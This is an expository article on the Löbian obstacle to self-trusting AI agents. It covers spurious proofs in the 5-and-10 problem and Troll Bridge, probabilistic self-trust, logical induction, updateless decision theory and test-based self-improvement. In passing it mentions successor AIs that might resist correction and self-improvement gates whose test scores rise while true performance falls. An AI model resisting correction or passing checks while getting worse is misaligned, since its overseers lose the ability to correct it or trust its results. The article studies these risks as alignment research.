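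The formalization also corrected a mistaken claim by Critch and colleagues that another program cooperates with CooperateBot. This program defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". If there is a proof that the program defects, then that conditional is provable too, because a conditional with a false first part is true. The program finds the proof of the conditional and defects. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot, once its limit is large enough.

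### The 5-and-10 problem

The same kind of conditional can mislead an agent that is simply choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Let A be the agent's choice and U the amount it receives:

```
U:  if A = 5, pay 5
    if A = 10, pay 10

A:  if PA proves "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)", take 5
    otherwise, take 10
```

The agent seems sensible, since it takes the smaller bill only if it can prove that the larger one is worth nothing. Let P be the statement in quotation marks. PA can reason as follows:

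1. Suppose □P.
2. Then A = 5, by the agent's code.
3. So U = 5, by the environment's code, and A = 5 → U = 5 is true.
4. Since A is not 10, A = 10 → U = 0 is true as well.
5. So □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, P.

PA proves P, so the agent takes the $5. P is true, though a reader of the blog post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* was puzzled that Löb's theorem could lead to proofs of false things. PA also proves A = 10 → U = 10 from the environment's code, and the two conditionals about the $10 bill together imply only that the agent does not take it. A proof like this is called spurious because, although valid, it shows that an action has a bad result only because the agent does not take that action. The agent mistakenly treats the conditional as a forecast of what it would get.

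This agent looks for a proof of one particular statement, but an agent that considers every combination of payoffs and acts on the first proof it finds can make the same mistake if it finds a spurious proof before the ordinary one.

A common repair is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. For example, a reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* has the agent take the $10 if it proves A = 5. Under this rule, a spurious proof that the $10 is worth nothing, combined with the ordinary proof that it is worth 10, would imply that the agent does not take it. The agent would then take it, making PA's conclusion false, so no such spurious proof exists if PA is sound. However, the rule also prevents the agent from ever proving in advance what it will do. If its proof system is unsound, the rule could make it take an action it has strong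 reasons to avoid.

Another repair sets the order in which the agent searches for proofs. The agent starts with the highest possible payoff and looks for a PA proof that some action achieves it, then moves on to lower payoffs. A commenter on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* favors a version in which the agent takes the action with the highest provable minimum payoff. A spurious proof that the $10 is worth nothing then has no effect. The agent acts only on proofs about the action it takes, so if PA is sound, it gets at least the payoff in the proof. However, it has to finish searching for proofs of high payoffs before it considers lower ones. If proof length is limited, it may take the $5 because the proof about the $10 is too long.

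The same commenter discusses a proof system that does not have the agent's source code among its axioms. Such a system cannot infer from the existence of a proof what the agent will do, so step 2 fails. Leaving out the source code reintroduces a strict separation between the agent and the world it reasons about. It would also prevent two FairBots from cooperating, because the argument that they cooperate depends on the code of both programs.

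Forced exploration makes the agent occasionally choose at random, so that it learns from experience what each bill is worth. Some of those random choices will be bad, and the experience can mislead the agent. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a variant in which a predictor pays a large reward if it expects the agent to take the $5. The predictor doesn't know when the agent will explore, so the random choices don't affect its prediction. The $10 therefore looks $5 better in each round. The agent learns to take it almost every time and misses the large reward.

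### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a 2019 blog post by Abram Demski, presents a problem that these repairs do not solve. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow it up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as an inconsistency in its logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and taking a worse route through the stream is worth 0. In a simplified form:

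```
U:  if A crosses and PA is inconsistent, −10
    if A crosses and PA is consistent, 10
    if A does not cross, 0

A:  if PA proves "A crosses → U = 10", cross
    otherwise, do not cross
```

This agent already looks for the best payoff first, which was enough to get the $10. Let Q be the statement "A crosses → U = −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose □Q, and suppose that A crosses.
2. A crosses only if PA proves A crosses → U = 10. Together with □Q, this means that PA proves that A does not cross.
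3. PA can also verify that it has proved A crosses → U = 10, and the agent's code says that A then crosses. So PA proves that A crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So □Q → Q.
6. By Löb's theorem, Q.

The agent does not cross. Demski doesn't find this strange, because an agent that acts only on proofs cannot prove PA consistent and so cannot prove the bridge safe. But Demski does find it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

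In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent's refusal to cross looks wrong. The agent follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and otherwise it compares expected payoffs. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose PA proves Q, the statement that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and the troll would blow up the bridge. This gives □Q → Q, so PA proves Q by Löb's theorem. The agent would stay off the bridge even if the payoff from an explosion were only −0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause an explosion and never weighs the risk against the possible gain of 10.

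Forced exploration fails in the same way if the troll also counts it as a bad reason for crossing. Demski states, without giving the proof, that the problem also affects exploring agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Such an agent might cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop. An agent that learns only from rewards can also have trouble, because the bridge blows up whenever it explores. However, it will cross from the start if its initial expectations are high enough, whereas an agent that reasons logically becomes certain that crossing will blow up the bridge, whatever it expected at first.

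Another proposal is to trust a conditional about an action if its proof is much shorter than any proof that the agent will not take the action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a similar counterexample that does not involve the troll.

In the replies to *Troll Bridge*, Demski compares the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player rejects it, reasoning that only bad players sacrifice their queen, so making the move would mean that the player is bad and will bungle the next moves.

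One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA is then inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Another commenter thought this inference was right for someone watching the agent step onto the bridge, but not for the agent while it is deciding. Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory see nothing wrong with an agent treating PA's consistency as something its action can control.

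The Gödel argument is a good defense of the agent that acts only on proofs, since that agent would cross only if PA were inconsistent. It doesn't apply to the probabilistic agent, which could cross because the odds are good, without having proved anything about PA. The probabilistic agent expects an explosion only because of a proof, and that proof works because the agent would act on it. If the agent could ignore the proof and cross because of the odds, it would get 10.

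Deciding when an agent should ignore a valid proof is hard. A commenter suggested letting the agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful. Demski replied that the troublesome proof is short, so the agent may find it before it has thought enough to judge when to stop. Demski prefers agents that learn the consequences of their actions from experience, even where this conflicts with what they can prove. The commenter worried that an agent willing to override its proofs might be unreliable in other situations.

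## Trust without proof, and whether the obstacle matters

Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its own reasoning, but an agent could also trust a successor because the successor is probably right. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025). If □A means "A has a probability of at least 90%", condition D2, which the proof of Löb's theorem uses twice, fails because A and A → B can each have a probability of 90% while B has only 80%. If □A means a probability of exactly 100%, D2 holds. Whether an agent can be certain of its own reliability then depends on how precisely it knows its own probabilities.

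### Knowing one's own probabilities

Suppose a system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about those probabilities. Let G be the sentence "you assign me less than 30%", addressed to the system. If the system always knows its probabilities exactly, G leads to a contradiction:

- If G's probability is below 30%, the system knows this, so it knows that G is true and gives it 100%.
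- If G's probability is 30% or more, the system knows this too, so it knows that G is false and gives it 0%.

In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed a slightly weaker kind of self-knowledge. If the probability of a statement φ is strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it is strictly between a and b:

a < ℙ(φ) < b ⟹ ℙ(a < ℙ(φ) < b) = 1

G's probability still cannot be 20% or 40%, because the system would then be certain whether it was below 30%. But it can be exactly 30%. The system is then certain that G's probability is between 29.99% and 30.01%, or within any narrower margin of 30%, but not whether it is below 30%. The system assigns a 30% probability to its being below 30%. This is consistent, because that is what G states.

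Christiano and colleagues proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities with this property exists. In a 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said Christiano took the result to mean that the impossibility of defining truth inside a system "is an artifact of demanding infinite precision" (edited transcript, MIRI 2014).

The proof shows only that such an assignment exists, and no program can compute it. A later MIRI construction, reflective oracles, has a similar drawback. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, it lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. An agent with that power can foresee everything its successor will do, so it doesn't need the abstract trust that the Vingean principle requires.

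Fallenstein argued in a 2014 note that an agent using this kind of probabilistic logic can still fall into the procrastination paradox. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) cites the note as evidence that many of the difficulties with proof carry over to early probabilistic logics.

### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, can be computed, though far too slowly for practical use. It treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of 70%. Every day a theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell shares. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could follow. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader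 can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

The algorithm simulates more and more of these traders and sets prices at which they cannot gain much as a group. If the prices kept deviating from a pattern that a fast program could find, a trader could profit from the error forever, so the prices must eventually follow the pattern. For example, unless a fast program can predict the digit better, the prices eventually give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, long before anyone calculates that digit.

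Traders can also exploit predictable mistakes in what the market expects of its own later prices. This leads to a self-trust theorem. Let ℙₙ be the probabilities on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. Roughly, for large n,

ℙₙ(φ | ℙ_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p

The inductor's current probability for φ, conditional on its later giving φ a probability above p, is about p or more. This is a probabilistic counterpart of the soundness schema. The inductor can be very uncertain about φ today and still expect its later confidence to be justified.

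The exact theorem covers any sequence of statements φₙ that a fast program can list:

𝔼ₙ[φₙ × J] ≳ p × 𝔼ₙ[J]

Here 𝔼ₙ is the expected value on day n, and φₙ counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. J is 0 if the later probability is at most p and rises smoothly to 1 as that probability goes slightly above p. The sign ≳ means any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. J has to be smooth because a sharp cutoff at 30% would bring back the contradiction for sentences like G.

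An agent that trusts its later beliefs still has no guarantee about its later actions. To judge an action, it also has to know what would have happened if it had acted differently, and the market never settles bets about actions the agent does not take. Troll Bridge, which Demski says affects agents using logical induction, is an example of this problem. The theorem also applies only in the long run. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and one bad rewrite might leave no later agent to correct them. *Seeking Collaborators* mentions Eisenstat's limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction.

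### When an updateless agent leaves itself alone

Demski and colleagues approach tiling through decision theory. They say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version when given the chance. Many agents fail this test even when they reason perfectly.

In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has seen heads can only lose by paying, so under most decision theories it should refuse. But before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average. An agent that follows one of these theories would therefore want to rewrite itself before the flip so that it would pay.

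Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, picks the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. A UDT agent pays the $10 without needing to rewrite itself. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, with a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. It's easy to show that a UDT 1.1 agent doesn't prefer to modify itself if its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how its code is written. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it. But Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already worked out all its later choices isn't really trusting anyone.

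UDT 1.0 chooses a response only to the observation it has just made, so it has to rely on its choices in other situations, which can leave it worse off. Suppose an agent must choose between a green and a red button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red this time too, and it would prefer to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

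Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action under five assumptions:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action fixes the agent's choice in exactly one other situation, and that choice is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: modifying itself is worth as much as only pretending to, if the agent was going to make the fixed choice anyway.
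- Faith in joint argmax: the agent expects at least as much from "whatever the best choice turns out to be" as from the best particular choice it can evaluate.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the choice that looks best in the other situation by itself is also part of the best pair of choices.
- Knowledge of decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

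Let m be a self-modifying action, m′ the pretence of it, and b the choice that m would fix. U(x, y) is the expected utility of doing x now and y in the other situation, where x does not modify the agent. B stands for "whatever is best there as part of a pair" and C for "whatever I will choose there". Then:

1. U(m) = U(m′, b), by fairness.
2. U(m′, b) ≤ the highest U(x, y) for any pair of actions.
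3. That is ≤ the highest U(x, B), by faith in joint argmax.
4. That equals the highest U(x, C), by coordination.
5. That equals the highest U(x), because the agent already knows that it will do C.

So some ordinary action is at least as good as m. The agent concludes this without knowing which action C is, as the Vingean principle requires.

Line 3 is the weak point. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A player might reasonably expect to find a good move, but this assumption requires an estimate at least as high as if the player had already found it. They call this almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent must also form expectations about its own expectations. The 2013 system of Christiano and colleagues could handle such expectations, but no program can compute that system.

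The theorem leaves other gaps. An agent might still modify itself when its options are tied. A rewrite that fixes one choice is also a much smaller change than building a new successor. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be loosened but not removed for agents that learn, because an agent cannot observe all the consequences of a permanent change in finite time.

They want to combine UDT with logical induction, but an agent would be mistaken to follow commitments based on a logical inductor's early beliefs, which are nearly arbitrary. They want the agent to use what it learns by thinking whenever that helps, as UDT already does with ordinary evidence. Suppose the coin in the mugging has an unknown bias and the agent sees some practice flips. If the predictor asks what the agent would do after those same flips, UDT pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If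 the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the flips it saw and pays. No one has yet worked out how to treat what an agent learns by thinking the same way.

### Is it an obstacle to anything?

In their 2013 paper, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the Löbian obstacle would prevent anyone from building advanced AI. Yudkowsky repeated that he was not claiming this in the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy. The others present were Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director; Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic.

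Steinhardt had taken "not a big obstacle" to mean a small one that AI designers would still have to overcome. Yudkowsky explained that the Löbian problem might not be an obstacle at all, because a future theory of AI might never run into it, or it might have a simple solution that everyone had missed. According to MIRI's transcript, he valued it as a precise problem that other people could work on and as a way to begin studying how agents reason about themselves. He thought it "kind of sad but still plausible" that the work would teach nothing about such reasoning.

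This answers the charge of exaggeration, but it doesn't show that the problem was a good one to choose. Steinhardt was more interested in how an AI with unlimited computing power could acquire a utility function that it is supposed to have but does not know. Yudkowsky said that MIRI had other open problems but none as precise. Karnofsky wanted to wait for better AI tools to help answer such theoretical questions. According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Yudkowsky replied that AI might develop too quickly to leave time for this, and that tools powerful enough to help might not be safe. Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei criticised the technical work on the obstacle.

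Steinhardt made a more specific objection to Fallenstein the same year. Software engineers already prove useful facts about complicated programs, often by grouping a program's possible states into a few classes that a computer can check. An AI could choose modifications that are easy to analyse this way and make each one only after proving it safe. Some safe modifications would have no proof, but the AI could do without them.

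Fallenstein answered that MIRI's work had started from requiring a safety proof for each modification. The difficulty was that an AI has to trust its successor's proofs without seeing them, not that some safe programs have no proof. Existing tools analyze what a particular program does, but the first AI in a long series has to approve a successor that will design further successors using ideas the first AI does not yet understand.

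Steinhardt also doubted that the problem was realistic, since human reasoning doesn't seem to run into it. Fallenstein agreed about human reasoning but did not think it reliable enough. Fallenstein expected that a digital copy of a person, trying to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to its own code, would either make a mistake and lose its original values or stop because it could not be confident enough in each change. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach the necessary confidence. Soares and Fallenstein gave a similar argument in 2014, noting that engineers already use formal methods for critical software such as autopilots.

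Fallenstein's answer explains why ordinary program verification does not solve the problem. The argument that the problem matters is weaker, because it assumes that an AI will make a huge number of changes, each of which could be disastrous, and that no independent check will catch the errors. One proof is enough if the approval mechanism never changes, as in the simpler version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators* suggested focusing on systems with a fixed part like this. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm such a system learns, the algorithm may contain agents that want to improve themselves.

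Another critic argued that the obstacle comes from a bad definition of trust. An agent that acts on its own proofs already relies on its logic being sound, even though it cannot prove this. If a successor produces a proof in the same logic, the agent has as much reason to rely on that proof as on its own, so trusting the successor should require only accepting its proofs.

Demski replied that the obstacle concerns proofs the agent has not yet seen. If the belief in soundness plays no part in the agent's reasoning, it can't help the agent approve a successor. If the agent adds this belief to its axioms, the new system has the same limitation as PA+1. Demski asked for a description of an agent that would behave differently, and thought the critic's suggestions seemed to restate the obstacle. A programmer could tell the agent to approve any successor that uses its proof checker, but then the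 programmer would be doing the trusting, and the rule wouldn't help the agent judge a successor with a different design.

### Testing changes instead of proving them

In the 2013 conversation, Steinhardt thought that logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI and that statistical ones could be very robust. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees for cases like those already tested. For example, after a thousand successful draws from a barrel, one can trust the next draw from the same barrel. But he thought that an AI that becomes much more capable faces new situations, and that each change to its code could cause a critical failure. He wanted proofs about how the AI reasons, not about the outside world, for which logic is a poor fit. The reasoning itself could be probabilistic.

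Current self-improving systems mostly rely on tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but does not require proof. It is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tries each new version on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50% with no change to the language model inside it. The Löbian obstacle does not arise because the agent never has to prove that a new version is better.

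Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that automated tests have limits too. They study a gate, meaning any program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. Suppose the current program scores 0, and a new one scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. Someone can write a new program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate must then either accept a program that is no improvement or reject one that is, so no gate can accept all improvements and nothing else.

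This limit comes from computability, not Löb's theorem, and it applies even to gates that never reason about their own soundness. A gate can still be safe. If it accepts only changes with valid proofs of improvement and its proof system is sound, it never accepts a bad change, but it misses infinitely many good ones.

Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can avoid this limit by measuring only what a program does within a fixed time. A program that has to run the whole gate first cannot finish in time, so the trick fails. But the measured score can then rise while the true score falls. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. Every update has passed the test without anyone trying to cheat. This supports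 Yudkowsky's concern about long series of rewrites, though an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Proof may also become more practical than it looked in 2013, since AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs. But this does not help an agent prove that its own formal system is sound.

### From a named problem to a small field

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda for MIRI listed the Löbian obstacle as an open problem in Vingean reflection, or reasoning about agents more intelligent than oneself. Vingean reflection was one of four topics under the design of reliable agents. Another was reasoning about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out, on which logical induction made the most progress.

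*Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant began publishing in 2018, places the obstacle within the broader subject of robust delegation, which concerns how an agent can build a more intelligent successor that still serves its goals. A solution to the Löbian obstacle would solve only part of this problem, because even a successor that reasons perfectly might pursue a poor measure of the agent's goals or resist correction.

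Few people work on tiling now. In late 2024 Demski was looking for collaborators without funding and knew of nobody else from the earlier research who was still pursuing it. Demski attributed this partly to people expecting advanced AI soon, since tiling results were still far from yielding practical advice. A few months later, Demski published *Understanding Trust* with two co-authors.

In a comment under *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains that he has also lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. Probabilistic results seem strong enough to him, and their solutions look less suspicious. He would also rather prove that a whole system is safe than have it prove every action safe. He still expects similar reasoning to matter for cooperation between agents, but hopes to use Payor's lemma there instead of Löb's theorem. The lemma states that if PA proves □(□P → P) → P, then PA proves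 P. Its proof needs neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence.
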